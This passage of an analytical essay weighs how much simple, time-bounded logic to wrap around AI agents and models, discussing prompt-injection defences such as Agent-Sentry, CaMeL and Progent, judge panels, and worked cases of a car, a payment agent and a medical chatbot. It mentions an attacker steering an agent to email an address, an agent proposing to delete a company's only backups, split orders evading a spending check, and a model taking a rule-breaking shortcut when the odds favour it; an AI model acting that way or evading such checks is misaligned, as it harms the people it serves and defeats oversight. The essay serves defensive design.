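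The comparison comes from a competing system's designers and covers only 126 legitimate runs. Their summary also gives a better result for Agent-Sentry, which allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs, but they tested that version on the same runs it had learned from. They argue that this is fair because the policies for CaMeL and Progent also covered every tool in the test. The figures in the table come from runs that Agent-Sentry had not learned from, so they are a better guide to its performance on new work.

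CaMeL is slow mainly because its models write and revise the plan, not because of its fixed rules. A system with an inspectable rule can therefore still be slow if the agent needs extra model calls to fit its work to the rule.

Its successors also need more preparation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to teams of agents that exchange messages. The model that writes the plan must specify how the program will use a tool's output before seeing any of that output. An ordinary agent can call a calendar tool and then read the result, but CaMeL's planning model needs the format in advance, say a list of events, each with a start time and a title. The standard descriptions of the test tools omitted these formats, so the researchers had to add one for every result before either version of CaMeL worked reasonably well. They regard this as a modest job done once for each set of tools. The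 work becomes ongoing if the tools change often.

Permission lists have a different weakness. In one of Sequeira and Iqbal's tests, a user sometimes wants to email a colleague called Lily, while in other tasks an attacker tries to make the agent email the same address. A list must either permit both emails or block both. On the larger set of recorded runs, which contains more such cases, Progent allowed only 69.2% of legitimate work. A more detailed rule could also check where the address came from, as Agent-Sentry's first layer does. But in this example that layer can only mark the email as doubtful, and the judge has to determine whether the user asked for it.

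### Whether a model should check a model

Besanson calls a check that needs another model call "structurally suspect" because it roughly doubles the time for each step and has the same kind of uncertainty it is supposed to limit. He allows a check to take about as long as a tool call, but never as long as a model call. If a check needs an understanding of language, he recommends training a deterministic classifier for it in advance or turning it into a fixed rule.

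The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because a judge can be smaller than the agent's model and write a much shorter answer. In Agent-Sentry, the judge adds 1.2 seconds to doubtful calls and nothing to the others. However, the delay still has no limit unless a timer stops the judge.

The second reason combines two kinds of uncertainty. A model may give different verdicts on the same action, and it may give the wrong verdict. A deterministic classifier removes only the first problem, as does a system such as LLM-42 that makes a model's text reproducible. If the classifier learned from a judge that misunderstood a certain type of payment, it will make the same mistake every time, and faster than the judge did. Besanson's advice still makes the timing easier to bound and lets engineers test exactly the checker that they will use.

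In his own tests, a simulated purchasing agent never broke a strict rule that the wrapper could evaluate exactly. The design nearly guaranteed this, since the wrapper blocked every order that broke such a rule. When he added errors to the rules or their enforcement, violations appeared in proportion to the errors. The result supports using fixed checks where a company can state exactly what it wants to forbid.

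*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example of a harmful command that a typical policy check would allow. An agent has to free space on a disk that holds database backups. It finds a folder called "active" and assumes that the folder contains backups still in progress, but these are the only copies from which the company could restore its data. The agent proposes to delete them. The check would allow this because the command is correctly written, the agent has permission to delete files on that disk, and it is doing what somebody asked.

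He and Yu propose sending such actions to a panel of models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. Members can read relevant information but cannot change anything. Riskier actions need stronger agreement, and some members can veto an action. In tests on 500 scenarios, a single model approved 18.5% of unsafe actions, compared with 0.3% for the panel. The median delay was 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. These error rates exclude the scenarios that He and Yu classed as ambiguous, where judging the meaning of an action is hardest.

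A panel of models helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three models each approve 18.5% of unsafe actions, and an action needs approval from all three. If their errors were independent, the panel would approve 0.185³, or 0.6%, of unsafe actions. If they all made the same mistakes, it would still approve 18.5%. He and Yu therefore require models from different families, although models trained on much the same text may still make some of the same mistakes.

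A fixed rule could also have saved the backups. The company could require a person to approve any deletion on the backup disk, whatever the agent's reason. It would only have to recognize beforehand that deletions there are dangerous, without defining which ones are mistaken. But like a cautious safety controller, the rule also stops harmless actions, and staff have to spend time reviewing every clean-up.

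Besanson uses queueing theory to estimate when a rule creates too much work for the people who approve actions. With one manager, random arrivals and varying decision times, the average wait is:

average wait = (share of time the manager is busy) / (decisions possible per hour − requests per hour)

Suppose the manager needs five minutes per request on average and can therefore decide 12 an hour. At six requests an hour, the manager is busy half the time, and the average wait is 0.5 / 6 of an hour, or 5 minutes. At nine an hour, it is 0.75 / 3 of an hour, or 15 minutes. If the wrapper refuses any request that has waited ten minutes, nine an hour is clearly too many. Six an hour also causes trouble, because without the time limit about 18% of requests would wait longer than ten minutes before the manager looked at them, compared with about 45% at nine an hour. Unless the company hires more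 managers or writes a narrower rule, the wrapper will refuse much of the agent's legitimate work because nobody was free to approve it.

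## How much simple logic to place around a learned model

A company whose managers cannot keep up with their approval queue has put too much logic around its agent, or the wrong kind. The comparison with processors suggests a general rule for how much to use. No published work appears to set out the argument in full, so this version is a reconstruction:

1. Multicycle processors buy predictable timing with speed.
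2. A wrapper stands to a learned model as a multicycle processor stands to a pipelined one.
3. If engineers can analyse how long some logic takes, they can also analyse what it does.
4. The more of this logic a system has, the safer it is.
5. The cost of the logic is known and acceptable.

None of the five premises holds without qualification. If they all did, builders should surround a learned model with as much simple, time-bounded logic as they can.

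### Speed and predictability in processors

In the textbook example, the single-cycle design was both faster and easier to time than the multicycle one, which counts against the claim that multicycle processors trade speed for predictability. SIC overlaps instructions and loses only about 6% of its speed, and MINOTAuR loses almost none. An engineer who accepts a much slower processor to get predictable timing may therefore be giving up speed unnecessarily.

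Out-of-order processors do trade predictability for speed, but the trade-off applies only to particular features. A wrapper's slowness is therefore no evidence that it is predictable, and a builder has to look at what causes the delay.

### A wrapper runs together with its model

A customer chooses either a multicycle or a pipelined processor and runs the whole program on it. A builder who adds a wrapper keeps the model, so the system has both delays. The two processors also give the same answers, whereas few wrappers could do the model's job. This objection defeats the second premise as it stands, because a wrapper adds to the response time without replacing the model, which made that time unpredictable.

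A closer match is a machine that contains both a fast unit and a simple one, like DIVA or the Virtual Simple Architecture. Lui Sha (2001) recommended this kind of pairing for software in an article that also describes the Simplex architecture. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's own, explains the idea with a student called Joe who has to write a sorting program. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one earns a B, and an incorrect one earns an F. Joe can write bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. He half remembers quicksort, which is much faster, but he has only a 50% chance of getting it right.

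Joe can run quicksort first and pass its output to bubble sort. For a list of 1,000 names, quicksort makes about 11,000 comparisons on average. If the output is in order, bubble sort checks it with 999 more comparisons and stops. If not, bubble sort sorts it, using up to 499,500 comparisons. Joe gets an A half the time and a B otherwise, so he avoids an F even though he still doesn't know whether his quicksort works.

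That last claim holds only if the system is protected from quicksort's faults. A faulty quicksort might lose a name, and bubble sort would then sort only the remaining 999. It might also run forever or overwrite the memory that bubble sort uses. The University of Illinois' *Well-formed Dependency and Open-loop Safety* (2017) therefore gives the rule "use but do not depend on" less reliable components. Joe should limit quicksort's running time, keep it out of bubble sort's memory and let it only rearrange a protected list, so that it cannot add or remove names.

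Unlike multicycle and pipelined processors in different computers, a wrapper and its model share a system, so some of the wrapper's logic has to keep the two separate. Combining them also changes what is needed to meet a deadline. Joe's program is usually about 40 times as fast as bubble sort's slowest run, but its own slowest run takes longer than bubble sort's because it also includes quicksort's time.

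### A punctual check can test the wrong condition

The purchasing rule holds any order of €50,000 or more for a manager, but an agent that needs supplies worth €62,000 could place two orders of €31,000, and both would go through. Each comparison finishes in microseconds and gives the right result, but the rule checks only single orders, and the company wanted to control spending. Besanson warns that if a rule misses a class of harmful actions, the system will be "auditable against the wrong specification".

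The data can also be wrong. If an F-16's navigation unit failed and gave the wrong attitude for the aircraft, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe separate hardware and software tests that guard against such failures.

Mistakes of this kind occur even in small systems. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a simple reactor-protection project in which all the faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. A proof that the program met those requirements would not have revealed those faults.

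The features that make a program easier to time, such as short code, few branches, bounded loops and little hidden state, often make it easier to read too. A manager who reads the €50,000 rule may well see that split orders could get around it and ask for a limit on the daily total. But a very large lookup table or a classifier made of 100 decision trees can be easy to time and still hard to understand. A builder therefore needs separate evidence that a check finishes on time, that it does what its rule requires and that the rule covers the hazard.

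### Dividing effort between a simple part and a complex one

Sha's article gives the best-developed reason to think that simple logic makes a system safer. It rests on three postulates about software: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of the article, gives the formula that Sha chose to fit them:

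R(t) = e^(−kCt/E)

R(t) is the probability that a program runs until time t without failing. E is the effort that went into developing it, k is a constant, and C is its logical complexity, the number of steps needed to verify that it is correct. The failure rate is kC/E, so it doubles if the complexity doubles and halves if the effort doubles.

Suppose a program with C = 1 and E = 1 fails on average once in ten years. The chance that it fails within a year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. Doubling the effort reduces this to 4.9%, and doubling it again reduces it to 2.5%, so each extra unit of effort lowers the chance by less.

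We can use the formula to test a popular method in which three teams write the same program independently and the system takes a majority vote. By the calculation in the University of Illinois slides, if each team has a full budget, the majority has a 97.5% chance of being right for the whole year, compared with 90.5% for a single program. If the teams share one budget, each program's failure rate triples and the majority's chance falls to 83.3%, so it would be better to spend the whole budget on a single program.

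A simple backup gives more reliability for the same money. Suppose the backup meets only the critical requirements, has a tenth of the main program's complexity and shares its budget. The system works if either part does. The table gives the probability that the system works for a full year. The backup's share of the budget includes the cost of the check that switches between the two parts.

| Simple part's share of effort | Complex part works | Simple part works | At least one works and the check is perfect | The same, if the check catches 90% of failures |
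|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | – | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 95.1% | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 81.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% | 97.9% |

In the 20% row, the complex part's failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 per year, and the simple part's is 0.1 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.05 per year. Their probabilities of failing within a year are 11.8% and 4.9%, and multiplying them gives a 0.6% chance that both fail.

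Giving the simple part the first 10% of the effort achieves most of the improvement and makes the complex part only slightly less reliable. An equal split is safest if the check is perfect, but if the check misses one failure in ten, giving 80% to the complex part and 20% to the simple part is safer, because a better backup doesn't help when the system fails to switch to it. To do better than the complex part alone, the check has to catch about 11% of failures if the simple part gets a tenth of the effort, and 48% if it gets half.

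### What the model assumes

These figures depend on the two parts failing independently. Foo reports that Sha assumed this and, in the main comparison, a perfect check, but accepted that neither is easy to achieve. If both parts follow the same mistaken requirement, they will fail together and the backup will not help.

The formula also assumes that failures occur at random and at a constant rate. But software fails when it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, and an attacker who finds one such input can use it again immediately. So a failure rate per year means very little for a language model that reads hostile emails.

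There is also no good way to measure complexity. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012), in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, note that engineers still mostly count lines of code, despite well-known problems with that measure, because the alternatives seem no better. Complexity is even harder to measure for a trained model. Its program may be short, but nobody knows how many steps it would take to verify what the weights do, and more training is not the same as more effort spent finding bugs. So nobody can use the formula to calculate the best split for a real wrapper. It does explain why a modest amount of simple logic can help a lot, if the check is good and the fallback does not share the model's mistakes.

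Besanson argues against relying on training penalties alone to keep a model from causing harm. Suppose a shortcut gains €100 when it goes well, and training attaches a penalty of €1 million to breaking a rule. A model that maximises its expected score will take the shortcut whenever the chance of a violation is below 100/1,000,100, or about one in 10,000. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it, whereas a wrapper can refuse the shortcut whatever the odds. This is a reason to include some fixed logic when a rule is absolute, but not to include a lot.

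### When more logic makes things worse

Sha's formula can be used to argue against adding more logic. If the simple fallback keeps a 20% share of the effort while its complexity grows from 0.1 to 1, perhaps because engineers keep adding exceptions, the chance that both parts fail within the year rises from 0.6% to 4.6%, even with a perfect check. The fallback is then as complex as the program it protects but has received only a quarter as much effort.

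The formula leaves out the benefit of covering more hazards. A monitor that checks for both obstacles and steep drops is more complex than one that checks only for obstacles, but it makes a rover near a cliff safer. Extra logic can therefore be worth its complexity when it addresses a new danger. Another layer against a danger the wrapper already handles well adds much less benefit.

Wassyng and colleagues conjecture that a program cannot be simpler than the problem it solves, so dividing it into simpler parts moves some of the complexity into the way the parts interact. They call this conservation of complexity. Nobody can test it precisely without a measure of complexity, but it fits a common experience with wrappers. Suppose one check requires an agent to encrypt any file containing customer data before emailing it, and another blocks encrypted attachments because it can't scan them. An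 engineer could verify each check in an afternoon, but together they would block every email with customer data attached.

Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, describe the same problem in mobile networks. One controller may raise throughput by using more resources while another saves energy by reducing them. Both decisions are reasonable, but together they can make the service worse. Existing remedies mostly rely on fixed rules that suppress one action or undo a change after performance has suffered.

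Wassyng and colleagues recommend separating safety functions from everything else. Canadian rules require the safety systems of a nuclear power plant to be completely separate from its control systems, and as isolated as possible from each other. At the Darlington plant, the safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code and the control system hundreds of thousands. Since the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with size, the safety systems were far more than ten times easier to analyse. The benefit came from keeping them small, with few connections to the rest. A wrapper that also formats outputs, records statistics and chooses between models would lose that benefit.

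A wrapper can also cause harm directly. The designers of the F-16 system ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". The automatic recovery must not start during aerial refuelling or landing, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, which puts the main purpose last, was critical to the system's acceptance. They also warn that run-time assurance adds components that can fail or be attacked.

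### What a check costs in time

Suppose a model takes a time m for each request and a check of its output takes c. If the system finishes one request before it starts the next, as a multicycle processor does:

latency = m + c
throughput = 1 / (m + c)

If the check has its own hardware, the model can start the next request while the check examines the previous output. Each request still passes through both, but the slower of the two now determines how many the system completes:

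latency = m + c
throughput = 1 / (the larger of m and c)

A check that needs only the user's input can run at the same time as the model, so it adds nothing to the latency unless it takes longer than the model does. For m = 100 milliseconds and c = 10, the three arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Latency | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model, then check, one request at a time | 110 ms | 9.1 |
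| Check overlaps the next model run | 110 ms | 10 |
| Input check runs alongside the model | 100 ms | 10 |

Overlapping requests recovers all the lost throughput but none of the lost latency, and it works only if the requests are independent. An agent usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next, just as an instruction may need the number that a load is fetching. A task with 20 such steps takes 20 × 110 = 2,200 milliseconds instead of 2,000, however much hardware the operator buys. The model can serve other users during the gaps, which helps the operator but doesn't shorten the wait for the user running the task.

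If a fast check sends a share p of the requests to a slower judge that takes a time j, the judge is busy for p × j per request on average. The formula for throughput becomes:

throughput = 1 / (the largest of m, c and p × j)

If the judge takes 1.2 seconds and handles 3.1% of decisions, which is Agent-Sentry's overall rate, p × j is 37 milliseconds, so a single judge can keep up with the 100-millisecond model. At the 15% rate that Agent-Sentry recorded for shopping, p × j is 180 milliseconds. The system can then handle only 5.6 requests per second, and a queue builds up if more arrive. Even at the lower rate, a request that reaches the judge takes at least 1.31 seconds.

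These formulas treat m, c and j as fixed. To guarantee a maximum latency, a builder must replace each with a proven bound or a timeout, and add the longest time a request can wait in a queue.

### What needless interventions cost

A builder can calculate beforehand how much delay a wrapper will add, but not how much trouble it will cause by blocking harmless actions. That depends on what people ask the system to do, which can change even if the wrapper doesn't.

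Suppose an agent pays invoices, and one payment in 10,000 would go to a fraudster, with an average loss of €20,000. The expected loss is €2 per payment, so a check that catches 90% of these frauds saves €1.80 per payment. Suppose the check also stops 3.6% of legitimate payments, about the rate at which Agent-Sentry's trained version blocked legitimate runs, and each stop takes €5 worth of staff time. These stops cost €0.18 per payment, so the check is well worth having.

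A second check of the same quality has only €0.20 of expected loss per payment left to reduce. Catching 90% of that saves €0.18, but the check's own needless stops cost about €0.17. A third check would save less than €0.02 and cost almost as much as the second. The first check is well worth its cost but the third would lose money, even though all three are equally simple and equally sure to finish on time.

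This calculation assumes that the checks' errors are independent and that staff judge every stopped payment correctly. The second assumption is doubtful. In 10,000 payments, the first check alone stops about 360 legitimate ones and, on average, 0.9 fraudulent ones, and staff who see 400 false alarms for every real one may start approving everything.

People can also turn a wrapper off. Hobbs and colleagues mention a pilot who thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable the F-16 system. If so, a false alarm could also remove all the protection the system would have provided afterwards.

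### Five questions for each kind of action

The right amount of logic depends on the harm an action could cause, so the analogy with processors cannot determine it. A builder can work it out by asking some questions about each kind of action, since asking them about a whole system is too coarse. In Besanson's example, a customer-service assistant answers routine questions and makes credit decisions in the same conversation. Perhaps only the credit decisions need strict rules.

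Before any of this, the builder should find out whether a simple program could do the whole job. If it could, Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding run-time assurance, and there is probably no need for a learned model either. Otherwise, the questions are:

1. How much time passes between the model's output and the point where nobody can prevent the harm? The longest possible time for the check and the default action together must be shorter than this. If it isn't, the builder needs a faster check or has to keep the system out of situations that develop so quickly.
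2. Can somebody state the hazard as a condition on data that the wrapper receives? If so, a fixed rule can test it. If not, a learned check or a person has to judge the action, and fixed rules can only limit how much damage a wrong judgement does.
3. Is there a default action that is safe whenever the check fails or runs late? Without one, the wrapper can warn somebody or ask for help, but a timeout only determines when the system stops working.
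4. Can somebody undo the action, and for how long? If the system can reverse it at little cost, the check can come afterwards and add no delay. If not, the check must come first.
5. What does a needless intervention cost? The answer determines how sure the check must be before it intervenes, and when another check stops being worthwhile.

The second question is easy to answer too optimistically. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them, whereas a camera supplies pixels, and translating one into the other can lose information. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, worked with a laboratory system of small cars that sometimes collided because the vision software misjudged their positions. The revised version reported a confidence level for each position, and the system stopped any car whose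 location was uncertain. A rule about distance was usable only once the data included this uncertainty. In trials, the revised version reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time.

Defaults need similar care. The University of Illinois course asks students how to make a push-button morphine pump safe for hospital patients. An overdose can kill, so when the software cannot determine whether a dose is safe, refusing it is the safer response, even though the patient stays in pain. But a car with a burst tyre cannot safely do nothing. It has to reach the side of the road, so the wrapper needs a controller that can get it there.

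The downside of intervening differs just as much. Hobbs and colleagues contrast fighter aircraft with lift doors. A door that reopens for no reason is a small nuisance, and people can take the stairs, so engineers accept many false alarms to avoid closing the door on someone. In a 1995 study for the F-16 system, pilots flew towards the ground and began to recover when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would not object to an automatic recovery that started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

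### A braking vehicle

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 m/s when an obstacle appears 40 m ahead. The car needs 25 m to stop, so it has 15 m to spare, which it covers in 0.75 seconds. The sensors, the check and the brakes must all respond within that time.

Speed and distance are enough to define the hazard if the perception system has reported the obstacle. A collision is irreversible, so the check must approve each command before the car carries it out. Braking is usually a safe default, but it is dangerous when a lorry is close behind. Needless braking can cause accidents as well as annoyance, so the wrapper should act only when little time remains to avoid a collision, as the F-16 system does.

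This evidence suggests using a small monitor with a proven time bound, on separate hardware. The multicycle approach, with its simple steps in strict order, is a good design to follow. Any further rule has to fit into the same 0.75 seconds and cover a hazard that the braking rule misses, and few candidates will do both.

### An agent that makes payments

Suppose an agent prepares a company's payments during the day, and the bank sends them all at five o'clock. Until then, anyone in the accounts department can cancel a payment at no cost. The time to harm is several hours for most payments, which is long enough to ask a person, so the difference between a 10-millisecond rule and a 10-second model call hardly matters.

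Some hazards are easy to state as rules. The wrapper can refuse a payment to an account that is not on the approved list, or one that takes the day's total over a limit. The daily limit also catches orders split into smaller payments. It is harder to write a rule for whether a new account number belongs to a real supplier, so a learned judge or an employee should decide. The default is not to pay, which may mean a late fee or an annoyed supplier.

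A daily limit is especially useful because it doesn't depend on recognising fraud. If the agent can send at most €5,000 a day to new accounts, an attacker can get no more than that in a day, however badly the judge performs. The company can lower the limit until the delays to real new suppliers cost more than the fraud it would prevent.

If the bank sends payments immediately and cannot recall them, the same checks have to run before the agent pays. Small payments to known accounts can still go through on fixed rules alone. For the rest, the agent should wait for the slower check, since a supplier will rarely notice a delay of a few seconds.

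### A chatbot that gives medical advice

A chatbot's advice causes harm only when somebody acts on it, which may be minutes or weeks later. If the advice is about medication, for example, a wrapper can't stop the user from taking the tablets. The system can send a correction, but it can't detect whether the user has already taken them, so it should check risky advice before showing it.

A fixed rule can catch some dangerous answers. The usual maximum dose of paracetamol for an adult is 4 grams a day. If the chatbot recommends 1 gram every four hours, a short program can calculate that this totals 6 grams a day and block the answer. If it recommends 1 gram four times a day, the program will allow it. But a user who also takes a cold remedy containing 500 milligrams of paracetamol four times a day will reach 6 grams. Unless the user mentions the remedy, the wrapper doesn't have the information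 to detect the hazard, however much logic is added. The chatbot could ask about other medicines first, but somebody has to foresee that the question matters.

Also, no default is always safe. Refusing to discuss chest pain may delay someone who needs an ambulance, and sending every user with a headache to a doctor wastes their time and the doctor's. For a few urgent symptoms, a fixed message telling the user to call emergency services is better than a refusal. Explaining what a blood test measures probably needs no such check.

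So a medical chatbot needs a small set of exact rules for doses and emergencies, and most of the remaining safety has to come from the model, learned checks and doctors who review samples of its answers. Guaranteeing that each check finishes within 10 milliseconds would add almost no safety. Of the three systems, this one gains least from simple, time-bounded logic, even though its mistakes can be as serious as the car's.

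### Whether the analogy adds anything

None of the five questions refers to a processor. Hobbs and colleagues already advise designers to ask whether a simple controller would be enough and whether the system is critical, and to balance missed dangers against false alarms. The question about undoing an action follows Besanson, who requires a human to decide while the action is still reversible. A sceptic can therefore argue that run-time assurance provides the whole procedure and that the comparison with multicycle processors is unnecessary.

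One could reply that run-time assurance was hard to apply without further guidance. Seven years after Sha's article, Crenshaw wrote that developers had found Simplex difficult to use because it wasn't clear what kinds of problems it solved. But her remedy was to describe those problems and the architecture more precisely, using examples from control systems and without drawing on processor design.

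The sceptic is right about the procedure, because removing the analogy would not change any of the questions or the answers for the car, the payment agent and the chatbot. Following the analogy literally would lead to worse choices, since it would mean using the same kind of logic for all three.

Research on processor timing is still useful whether or not a wrapper resembles a multicycle processor, because a wrapper is a program that runs on a processor. The methods for bounding a program's running time therefore apply to it, as do the distinction between latency and throughput and the warning that a faster part can make the whole slower. An engineer who has to prove that a car's monitor responds in time needs these results.
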